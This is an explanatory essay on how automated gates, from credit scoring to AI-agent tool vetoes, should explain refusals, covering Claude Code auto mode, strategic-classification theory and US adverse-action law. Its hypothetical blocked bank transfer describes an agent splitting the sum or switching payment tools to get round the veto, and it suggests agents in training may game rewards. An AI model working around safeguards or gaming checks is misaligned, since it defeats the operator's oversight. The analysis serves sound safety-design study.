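# Explaining refusals and vetoes to the people affected by them

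## Who is affected when an automated check blocks an action

Lenders, online platforms and AI companies use software to decide whether a request may go ahead. A scoring model rejects a loan application, a moderation system keeps a post from appearing, or a filter stops a chatbot's answer. Similar software now checks the work of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as run commands or change an account. A *gate* is an automated check that allows or blocks a request or action before it takes effect.

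Whoever runs an automated check has to decide what to tell the people affected when it blocks an action. Explanations range from an error code to an itemised list of reasons. If an AI agent proposed the action, the message can also go back to the model. Given the reason, the model may do what the rule requires, try the same thing again, or look for another way to get the same result. Researchers have begun to measure which of these happens.

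### Where gates sit

Credit scoring is the most familiar case. A model scores an applicant on their debts, income and payment history, and the lender declines anyone who scores below a cut-off. In the United States the lender must then give the applicant its main reasons.

Platforms run posts and accounts through classifiers, programs that sort an input into categories such as spam or harassment. Many removals happen after a post is public, so a takedown only loosely counts as blocking an action, but it leaves the user in much the same position as a block would, and the user can often appeal.

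Most automated checks compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Any threshold produces some *false positives*, which are blocks on things the check should have allowed. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of gates for phishing, content moderation and fraud, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues point out that a threshold that looks good on test data doesn't guarantee how often legitimate inputs will be blocked in use. The problem is worst where real offences are rare. In one setting they tested, 2% of emails are phishing, so every 10,000 emails include 200 phishing emails and 9,800 legitimate ones. A gate that wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate emails would block 98 of them.

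Classifiers may check both what a user sends to a chatbot and what the model writes back. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes filters that look for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Although this target is narrow, Anthropic warns customers that the filters may occasionally block legitimate requests.

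An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and fill in its arguments. A gate can read each call before it runs, and a block at that point is a *veto*. A call can break the operator's policy because the tool is forbidden, a condition on its use is unmet, or the call touches a resource the agent has no authority over. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for testing such gates, concentrates on violations that use permitted tools, which a gate can't detect from the tool's name alone. For example, a bank may allow transfers but cap the amount, so the gate also has to read the arguments and the state of the account.

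One such gate, auto mode, became the default in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Claude Code had previously asked users to approve commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

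The automated check sometimes blocks harmless actions and sometimes allows actions it should block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the rates for both mistakes. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and tends towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The first pass alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The two together block 0.4%, measured on 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff, but they let through 17% of a small set of 52 actions in which an agent really had overstepped.

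### A model's refusal and an outside block

A *refusal* is a decision not to give a person what they asked for, and either a model or a gate outside it can make that decision. A model that declines writes the reply itself and can include a reason. When a gate blocks a request before it reaches the model, the chatbot has no record of the block if the user later asks what happened.

*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level from model-level refusals. In a system-level refusal the user gets an error message or nothing, while in a model-level refusal the model responds in words. The researchers detect model-level refusals by searching the first 20 characters of the output for phrases such as "I cannot". None of the open-source models they tested showed any sign of an outside filter.

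An error message from such a filter can give very little detail. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reproduces one from Microsoft's Azure service, which blocked a question about hunting down a human before OpenAI's o4-mini had generated anything. The developer received error code 400 and a sentence attributing the block to the "content management policy". The message didn't identify which part of the policy the question broke.

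Other providers attach more information to a block. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text and failed input checks arrive as errors. A block by a safety classifier arrives as a technically successful response with a refusal marker, a policy category such as "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation, so a developer who watches only the error rate will miss it. Anthropic also advises developers to write their own message for users, so what users read depends on the developer.

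*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models give different kinds of reasons for refusing. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time and declined 77% of the time, and an outside safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. Of the models' own refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited inability. These proportions varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. The researchers call the filter's block in some ways "a maximally bare refusal" and leave those cases out of the rest of their analysis. Their findings on wording therefore cover refusals the models wrote themselves, and a person blocked by an outside filter may get a much less informative message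 than the 70% figure suggests.

Two terms for that message recur in research on agents. A *bare denial* contains only the fact that the action did not go through. A *reasoned denial* also includes the rule that was broken, and sometimes what would satisfy it.

### Three recipients

The *affected person* is the customer, user or applicant whose request, post or account an automated check has blocked. If they know the reason, they may be able to correct a wrong record, supply a missing document, or appeal. They may also conclude that the decision is fair and take their request elsewhere.

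The *operator* is the business, administrator or developer that runs the system and is responsible for it. Unlike the other two, the operator can change the rule. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic lets administrators list the code repositories, storage and domains that the classifier should trust, and the classifier treats any other destination as a possible leak. If the classifier keeps stopping engineers' agents from saving to the company's own storage, the operator can probably fix this by adding a line to the settings.

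The operator needs more than a count of blocks to find such a pattern. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier with openly available weights, argues that a safe-or-unsafe verdict is enough to stop a request but not to run a service. The classifier also outputs the policy category and a confidence score, so an operator can block a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt automatically, send a doubtful case about regulated advice to a human, and audit false positives rule by rule.

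The third recipient is the model. A denial becomes part of the text the agent uses to choose its next step, which may be to meet the requirement, try a different action, ask the user a question, or stop. Anthropic's description of auto mode says that the agent receives the reason for the block with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system halts the agent and hands control to a person. Anthropic argues that false positives therefore do little harm, since each one requires only a single retry and the agent usually finds an alternative.

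Agents do not always recover from a wrongly blocked action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a different gate, AttriGuard, which in one set of runs blocked nine calls that were within the agent's authority. In all nine cases, the agent finished without achieving the authorised outcome for the simulated user, though nine is a small number.

The recipients need not get the same message, or get it at the same time. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) proposes a gate that can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback, for example that a required user ID is missing. After feedback, the agent revises the call and retries, up to a set limit. If it runs out of attempts, the gate permanently blocks the call and alerts a human, who gets the full interaction history and all the feedback. Claude Code also lets operators attach their own checks, called hooks. When a hook blocks a prompt, the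 user sees the reason and the model does not, but when it blocks a tool call, the reason goes to the model.

### A blocked bank transfer

Banks are still deciding how much to let AI agents do with customers' money. Citi does not allow outside agents to carry out transactions on its digital banking platforms, and Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Those policies concern agents that customers bring with them. The question of how to explain a refusal is simpler in a hypothetical case where the agent belongs to the bank, because one business runs both the agent and the check that blocks it.

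A customer asks the bank's support chat to send $4,000 to an account they have not paid before. The support agent, a language model with access to the payment tool, fills in the amount and account number and proposes the transfer. The gate checks the proposed transfer against the bank's policy and blocks it because the customer has not confirmed it and the bank has not verified who owns the receiving account.

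Researchers see vetoes on similar grounds in tests. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) placed a gate between language models and the tools of simulated retail, airline and telecom businesses. The gate blocked 1,702 calls, including 338 that tried to change something without the customer's confirmation and 268 that tried to act on a resource the customer did not own. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works once, so approval of a $400 transfer could not be used for a $4,000 one. The customers were simulated and all five models came from the Qwen family, so the counts are better evidence of the kinds of mistake agents make than of how often a real bank would see them.

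If the gate returns only "Transfer not completed" and the agent passes this on, the customer has to guess whether the cause is a low balance, a frozen account, a mistyped number or suspected fraud. They might be able to confirm the transfer in a few seconds, but nobody has asked them to. If the receiving account belongs to a swindler, knowing the reason for the block might have made the customer stop and check. Without it, they may send the money some other way.

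The agent is hardly better placed. It could ask the customer to confirm or request an ownership check, but it has no grounds for either. The obvious move is to submit the same call again. When Sankar and colleagues gave agents bare denials, one of the smaller models was blocked 271 times over 141 distinct actions, or nearly twice per action. The agent might also split the sum into smaller transfers or try another payment tool. If that got the money out, it would be a *workaround*, which means reaching the blocked outcome by another route without permission. Given only a bare denial, the agent might do this with no indication that it was evading a safeguard rather than fixing a technical fault.

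The bank's log shows one more block. Staff cannot tell from it whether the customer forgot to confirm, the confirmation screen is broken, ownership checks are running late, or somebody is trying to trick the agent into paying a thief. They therefore do not know whether to involve an engineer or the fraud team. They also cannot tell whether the gate was right to block the payment. It was right in this case, because neither requirement had been met. If the bank had verified the account and the customer had confirmed, but the record had not reached the gate, the block would have been a false positive and the log would have shown the same three words.

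### Kinds of evidence

Working out what the customer, the agent and the bank would each do with a reason requires both argument and facts. Theory can explain what reasons are for and when knowing a rule lets people satisfy it only on paper, but it can't show how often this happens. Legal texts specify what a lender or platform must disclose and sometimes what it must withhold, but not whether anybody understands the resulting notice. Official records count notices, appeals and reversals, often in very large numbers, but the appeal figures omit people who give up without appealing.

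Surveys and field studies can reach some of those people and ask what they understood and did next, but they rely on memory and on whoever agrees to answer. Experiments on people vary the message and hold the rest constant, so they can isolate the effect of the wording. However, a participant who is refused an imaginary loan has little to lose. Reading the messages alone cannot replace either method. Li and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not test whether a style of refusal affects trust, shame or attempts to negotiate.

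Experiments on models can give an agent the same task with different denials. Sankar and colleagues ran each customer-service task once with bare denials and once with denials that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Results from such experiments may not apply to other models, or to a real customer waiting for money.

Observing deployed agents involves real stakes, which experiments lack. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the gate is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure includes both correct blocks and false positives, and without a comparison group, we can't know what those agents would have done after a different message.

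## Theory: what reasons are for, and when they help people game a rule

The case for giving reasons is older than automated checks. Lawyers have mostly defended reasons as a way to catch mistakes and to treat people with respect. Computer scientists have added a more practical use, which is to show people how to get a different answer next time. The main objection is that the same information can help people pass a check without having the quality it tests for.

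### Finding mistakes

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. The city sent recipients its reasons seven days ahead and let them reply in writing. The justices found no fault with the content of this notice, but they held that due process also required a hearing before the payments ended, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal. Recipients needed notice "detailing the reasons" and a chance to answer them in person.

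Two of the people who sued show how a reason helps. The city stopped Juan DeJesus's payments because he had refused counselling for drug addiction, and he replied that he didn't use drugs. Altagracia Guzman risked losing hers for not helping the city to sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy requiring this help did not apply to her. They could not have disputed the fact in his case, or the use of the rule in hers, without knowing the city's reasons.

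This argument depends on the stakes. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed a welfare recipient's possible loss against the government's interest in deciding quickly and cheaply. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people who were not entitled to the money and could never repay it, and that nobody could predict the result of the next such balancing. A person whose harmless question to a chatbot is blocked has much less to lose than a welfare recipient. The constitutional duty also binds governments rather than private lenders and platforms, although the argument about mistakes applies to them too.

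Two of its premises are empirical: that a meaningful share of decisions are wrong, and that people can use a reason to correct them. The justices doubted that written replies were enough, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively. New York's officials pointed out that most people did not challenge the end of their payments. That could mean that most of the decisions were right, or that many people gave up.

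In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Citron argues that people often get no meaningful notice of an automated decision and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. Programmers also alter rules when they turn them into code, so a notice may quote an official rule that the program did not apply.

Citron also criticises the cost-benefit test that courts took from a later case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Working out a computer system's logic is a large one-off cost, while the benefit builds up over many corrected decisions. If an investigation costs $100,000 and each correction is worth $500, the investigation looks unreasonable in any single case but pays for itself after 200 corrections. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the related point that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run.

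Regulators could look for such errors, and recent American proposals have focused on this kind of oversight. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals also need a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right is worth little unless someone considers the objection and has the power to change the result. Whether individual challenges find errors that audits miss is another empirical question, and it depends on who complains. If the worst-treated people rarely complain, their cases will stay hidden.

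Reasons may matter even when a decision is correct and final. In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people care whether an authority treated them fairly, as well as what they got, and that this affects whether they obey. Researchers call this kind of fairness procedural justice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) applies the idea to credit. On this view, a refused applicant deserves to know which factors dominated the decision, even if she can't change any of them. This is a moral claim, so no survey could refute it. A separate prediction, that people who get reasons will trust the lender more or follow its rules more willingly, can be tested. A vague or boilerplate reason might have no such effect.

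### Explanations as advice

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been approved on £45,000. To find such an explanation, the lender looks for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would alter the model's output. The lender can do this without publishing the model, and the applicant doesn't need to understand how it works.

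Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one in future. The income example can do all of this. An applicant who earns £50,000 can see that the lender has the wrong figure, and one who earns £30,000 learns what income to aim for. However, the smallest sufficient change isn't always the main reason for the refusal. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around what is easiest to change might conceal that the decision largely depended on a fixed characteristic such as race. The applicant would then get useful advice but wouldn't learn of her best ground for a complaint.

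Advice is only useful to someone who can follow it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things within their control. For a person with features *x*, they search for the cheapest action *a* that turns a refusal into an approval:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

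Here *f* is the model, +1 means approval and *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to that person. The set excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger or holding half a credit card. If no action in the set leads to approval, the person has no recourse.

Ustun and colleagues tested how ordinary design choices affect recourse. They trained a series of models on data from 30,000 credit card customers, pushing each to use fewer features than the last. The error rate barely changed, but the sparser models left some people with no recourse. Among those who still had it, the median person had to move 39 percentile places on some feature, up from 20. The obstacle was a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest asking about recent defaults instead. Only the lender could make that change, so a better-worded notice would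 not have helped these applicants.

Even an action that looks possible can backfire. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could get credit with $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If the lender mentions only income, the applicant may move to a better-paid job. That resets their time in the job to zero, and the lender may refuse again. Waiting for a raise would have improved both income and time in the job, so a raise of less than $5,000 might have been enough.

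Following a lender's advice can also have side effects outside the loan. Someone who stays in a job to please a lender may pass up another with better health insurance. To give advice that suits each applicant, the lender would have to know about their health, family and plans, which is a serious intrusion. Offering several routes avoids this problem, but an outsider who saw enough of them could reconstruct the model. The lender may also retrain the model while the applicant is still saving. Wachter and colleagues have therefore proposed treating the explanation as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the loan.

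These objections are strongest when a model scores a person's circumstances, and weaker when a gate checks for a definite step. In the earlier example of the blocked bank transfer, the customer can confirm the payment without changing anything else the gate checks. Field studies, which Barocas and colleagues say are essential, are needed to find out how often people can act on the explanations they get and what burden this places on them.

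### When passing the check is cheaper than improving

Some changes reverse a model's decision without making the applicant a better borrower. Ustun and colleagues calculated that one refused applicant in a German credit data set could get approved by taking a smaller, shorter loan and having a telephone. Borrowing less probably makes repayment easier, but it's hard to see how a telephone would. For a 28-year-old in another data set, the list of changes included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which no lender would want to advise.

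Wachter and colleagues avoid claims about cause and effect. Their counterfactual explanations describe what a decision depended on, even if that dependence makes no sense. In their example, if a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, then "if they weren't a Capricorn, I wouldn't trust them" is an accurate explanation. This makes counterfactuals easy to generate, but the method can't be used to distinguish good financial advice from a trick.

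*Strategic classification* is the study of how people adapt to a decision rule. *Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper models the situation as a game in which the institution publishes its rule, and each person then changes their features from *x* to *x′* if the gain from approval exceeds the cost *c*(*x*, *x′*).

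A hypothetical loan applicant is 20 points short of the required score and values approval at 80. Paying down debt would close the gap and lower the risk of default, at a cost of 60. A cosmetic change would close the gap at a cost of 20 but leave the risk unchanged. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) mentions a real practice of this sort, where creditworthy people open a certain number of credit lines to raise their scores.

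| Applicant's choice | Cost | Net gain if both changes count | Net gain if only debt counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay down debt | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Make the cosmetic change | 20 | 60 | −20 |

If the lender's rule rewards both a cosmetic change and paying down debt, the applicant makes the cosmetic change. If the rule counts only debt, the applicant pays it down, and both applicant and lender are better off. Disclosure reveals the weakness in the first rule, but the lender created that weakness by choosing what to score. Under the second rule, the lender can explain its denials freely. A denial without reasons might prevent the cosmetic change, but it might equally prevent the repayment, since the applicant would not know that debt was the problem.

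The result depends on the numbers. If paying down the debt also saves 45 in interest, its net cost is 15 and it beats the cosmetic change under either rule. If paying down the debt costs 90 instead, nobody in this position improves, however clear the notice. If the cosmetic change wears off and has to be renewed for each loan, buying it for four loans costs 80, compared with 60 for paying down the debt once. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) studies people who face a long series of checks designed to encourage improvement. In its simulations, never gaming was the best of the strategies considered.

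Gaming can also fail, for instance because the lender detects it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between easy manipulation that may fail and harder improvement that is sure to work. People close to the threshold choose manipulation in every version of the model. People further away choose to improve when improvement takes little effort, but when it takes a lot, everyone who acts manipulates. If this is right, applicants who narrowly miss the threshold, like the one in the example, are the most likely to misuse an explanation, and they also need the least help to qualify.

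*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeated an experimental set-up from Hardt and colleagues to test how much gaming reduces a model's accuracy. A model that ignored strategic behaviour was 81% accurate when nobody adapted and about 54% accurate, little better than a coin toss, when everyone did. A model that correctly anticipated the changes was about 80% accurate. Because the adaptation was simulated, the drop in accuracy shows what would happen if people responded as the theory assumes, but isn't evidence that they do. An AI agent in training may fit that assumption better than people do, with reward taking the place of the loan.

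### Making improvement worthwhile

Hardt and colleagues measure the institution's accuracy against people's original features, so their model cannot represent someone who becomes a better borrower. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for real improvement. In its classroom example, a student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers, and the teacher sees only the test and homework marks.

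Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only one of the marks counts, the student gains more per hour by being dishonest. But if the teacher adds the two marks with equal weight, studying earns 4 points an hour and dishonesty earns 3, so the student studies.

This stops working if dishonest methods earn points fast enough. At 5 points an hour instead of 3, the student can match an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, and has 0.2 hours to spare. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme can then get the student to study, as long as higher marks never lower the grade. The general condition is that no mix of other activities can produce marks at least as good as studying does in less time.

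For refusals, this suggests that naming several connected reasons could be safer than naming one. A restaurant can raise its ratings with fake reviews or its visitor numbers by paying people to check in, but better food improves both. The model assumes that people know how their efforts affect their scores and choose the best option. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes this assumption, since applicants may not fully know the rule or how one feature affects another. A refusal notice may fill some of those gaps, but researchers would have to test that on real applicants.

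The institution also has to know whether the behaviour it rewards causes the outcome it wants. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as a response that changes the true outcome, and gaming as one that changes only the prediction. In its example, an employer favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the rule encourages gaming, because candidates who rush out extra contributions don't become more skilled. The employer's data could show the same correlation in both cases.

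Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that reward improvement could use it to discover which features cause which, and that is itself a hard problem. But a rule can encourage improvement without scoring only causal features. A test score doesn't cause skill, but if learning the material is easier than faking the score, a rule based on the score will still lead people to learn. So whether an explanation encourages gaming depends on which features cause the outcome and how hard it is to improve rather than fake them, and the lender may know neither.

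The word "gaming" also implies a judgement, usually the institution's. Miller and colleagues cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exert some control over a rule that governs them. A creditworthy applicant who makes a cosmetic change to get round a bad scoring rule has arguably corrected a false positive.

### The cost of a stricter rule

An institution that expects gaming can raise its cut-off instead of changing what it measures. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose honest score is at least 600. If cosmetic points cost 1 each and approval is worth 80, anyone who starts above 520 will buy enough points to reach 600. The lender can stop this by moving the cut-off to 679. An applicant who starts at 599 would then have to spend 80 on points and would gain nothing overall, while one who starts at 600 would spend 79 and still gain 1.

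The lender now approves exactly the people it wanted, but a qualified applicant who starts at 600 has to spend 79 on changes of no real value to get a loan worth 80. Milli and colleagues call the average cost to qualified people of being accepted the *social burden*. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that this burden rises whenever an institution becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming.

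The burden can also fall unequally. If cosmetic points cost some applicants 2 each, perhaps because they have less money or worse advice, then those who start below 640 can't profitably reach 679. The lender will refuse those who start between 600 and 639, although they are as creditworthy as other people it approves. Milli and colleagues show that stricter thresholds widen such gaps between groups, and illustrate this with American credit score data. They concede that real people are unlikely to calculate their best response exactly. The size of the burden therefore has to be measured, and it could be larger for people who don't know the rule.

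Hiding a threshold of this kind can lead to wrongful refusals. A qualified applicant at 600 who doesn't know that the real cut-off is 679 will do nothing to raise their score, and the lender will wrongly refuse them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error when an institution hides a rule that it designed to resist gaming. The paper gives a condition under which this price is positive, meaning that the institution itself would make fewer errors by disclosing the rule. This refutes the assumption that secrecy must favour the institution, though it doesn't show that disclosure is always better.

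### What a denial gives away

Outsiders can also often learn a secret rule from its decisions, which is why Hardt and colleagues say that secrecy "is not a robust solution". Suppose an online eligibility checker answers only yes or no, and its hidden income requirement could be any of 100 round figures. A person can find the figure in at most seven tries by halving the range each time, so stating it in the refusal saves them only those tries. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

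Sometimes the reason itself needs protecting. For example, a login page may answer a failed attempt with either "no such user" or "wrong password". The message helps an honest user see which entry to correct, but it also reveals to a stranger whether an account exists. In *Security problem*, d0rkpress reported this behaviour in the publishing software WordPress. An attacker can submit a long list of likely names and keep those that produce the password error. SysReptor's *user enumeration* describes the next steps, which include guessing common passwords, trying passwords from old data leaks and contacting the users under false pretences.

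The usual remedy is to deny the login without giving a reason. UT Austin's security rule *failed login provides no info* requires an error message that indicates only that the login failed. Documentation for the security scanner ZAP also warns against differences in page titles, headers and redirects, and SysReptor recommends similar response times for real and invented accounts. The site can still record the true cause in its own log for the operator.

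The case for silence is strong at a login page because the site doesn't know who is asking, the answer may concern somebody else, and trying again takes almost no effort. A refused loan applicant has usually proved their identity and is asking about their own file, so the login page is a poor argument for denying them an explanation. A filter on a chatbot or an AI agent can be more like the login page, since an attacker may be able to reword a blocked request many times. Money-laundering law sometimes forbids a bank to give its reasons because they could tip off the wrong person. For other gates, the operator can measure the risk of giving reasons by comparing how many attempts testers need to get a forbidden request through when refusals include reasons and when they don't. If the difference is small, limiting attempts will protect the gate better than silence, and honest users can still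 learn what went wrong.

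## Legal texts: reasons for refused credit in the United States

Applicants who are refused credit in the United States have a legal right to know the lender's main reasons. Congress created this right in the 1970s, when loan officers made many decisions by hand, and it applies equally when a lender uses a machine-learning model. The rules forbid some uninformative answers, but they let lenders choose between methods that can produce different reasons for the same person.

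### Two statutes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs consumer reports, the files that agencies such as Equifax keep on people's debts and payments. A lender that refused someone because of a report had to tell them so and name the agency. The applicant could then check the file for mistakes, but the lender didn't have to reveal which entry had counted against them.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Senate committee behind the amendments expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where their finances fell short, and to be able to correct decisions based on wrong information.

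The ECOA and the FCRA have different purposes. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, describes the ECOA notice as a way to make lending decisions transparent and guard against discrimination. The FCRA notice alerts people that a decision was based on negative information. Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) notes that the FCRA also covers refusals of insurance and employment. However, the FCRA protects only consumers, while the ECOA also protects businesses that apply for credit.

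Regulation B contains the detailed ECOA rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took it over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the notice rules and an official commentary on how to apply them.

### When a lender owes a notice

A lender must notify the customer when it takes *adverse action*. The CFPB's definition includes refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms the applicant requested, unless the lender offers something else and the applicant takes it. It also includes closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the change applies to substantially all accounts of that class. A bank must therefore notify a customer if it cuts their credit limit because they missed payments to other lenders. It generally doesn't have to if the missed payments were on the account itself,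 or if it raises the interest rate on every card of the same type.

Many automated refusals fall outside this definition. Under the CFPB's commentary, a card declined at the till is generally not adverse action. The ECOA also would not require a notice for the blocked bank transfer described earlier, because the customer was moving their own money, not asking for credit. However, a refusal during an online eligibility check can count. If a lender evaluates someone's details and tells them it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, the lender has refused an application, even if the person thought they were only enquiring.

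The lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and an account holder within 30 days of taking adverse action on an existing account. If the lender makes a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't accept, it has 90 days from the counteroffer to send notice. It can avoid sending a second letter by including its reasons for refusing the original request with the counteroffer.

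When an application lacks information, the lender can refuse it as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness. The notice must specify what is missing, set a reasonable deadline for providing it and warn that the lender will otherwise drop the application. Of the notices in section 1002.9, this one comes closest to a denial that explains both what was wrong and how to fix it. If the lender already had enough information to decide, it cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusal.

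Lenders can include the reasons in the refusal letter or just tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. In the second case, applicants get the reasons only if they ask. They have 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. An applicant who is refused 30 days after applying and asks on the last day allowed could get the reasons about 120 days after applying.

Business applicants have weaker rights than consumers. A business with revenue of $1 million or less gets roughly the same protection, although the lender can disclose the right to reasons when the business applies rather than after a refusal. A larger business gets written reasons only if it asks in writing within 60 days. Lenders that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year can give all of this information orally.

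### What a reason must contain

Regulation B requires a statement of reasons to be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. A lender can't merely cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The ban on citing a failed score matters most for automated checks. Every applicant a scoring model rejects has failed to reach the qualifying score, so citing that failure only repeats the refusal. It doesn't help the applicant find a wrong entry in their record, and it would let a lender hide any factor that went into the score.

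The reasons must also be accurate. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and it forbids omitting any principal reason, even if its link to repayment is obscure. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender must disclose "age of automobile". If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

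When a lender combines a score with human review, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes scoring but is refused at review gets the reviewer's reasons, even if the model scored some of the same factors. When a score falls in a grey area and a person makes the final decision, the notice must include reasons from both stages.

According to guidance in the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but no rule fixes the number. A lender that refused credit for five principal reasons could not leave one out to shorten the letter.

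A lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most readers can guess that the period was too short, but "number of accounts" is harder to interpret because it could mean too many or too few. In 1976 the Senate committee gave a short residence in the area as an example of something useful for applicants to know, which is more detail than the commentary now requires.

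### The sample forms

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002 — Sample Notification Forms* gives lenders wording they can copy. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 common reasons, such as "unable to verify income" and "limited credit experience", with a space for others. Form C-3 is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring. Its example reasons are insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report. Form C-5 explains how to request the reasons but doesn't state them.

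A lender that uses a form properly satisfies the content rules, so it has a strong incentive to stay close to the form's wording. But if no listed reason is accurate, the lender must add one or use the space marked "other" rather than tick the nearest. For example, the appendix describes a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. This lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" might lead the applicant to supply more references that the lender will ignore.

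### The credit score as a separate disclosure

Since 2011, the FCRA, as amended by the Dodd-Frank Act, has also required lenders to disclose any credit score from a consumer report that they used in a refusal. They must also give the applicant the score's date, the range of possible scores, the name of whoever provided it, and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) revised the sample forms so that one letter could meet the requirements of both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the FCRA.

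A letter may therefore contain two similar lists of reasons. Suppose high card balances have lowered an applicant's credit score, but the lender refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low for the amount. Standard credit scores don't take income into account. If the letter listed only the factors behind the score, the applicant might spend a year paying down the cards and then get the same refusal. The official commentary prevents this by stating that the key factors behind a credit score do not satisfy the ECOA's duty to give reasons. Disclosing that the lender used a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused because the report showed overdue debts, it must give those debts as the reason.

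The FCRA notice must also state that the reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. Only the lender can explain the refusal, although the agency can correct errors in the file. The FCRA requires the key factors to be listed in order of importance, while section 1002.9 sets no order for the principal reasons.

### Drawing reasons from a scorecard

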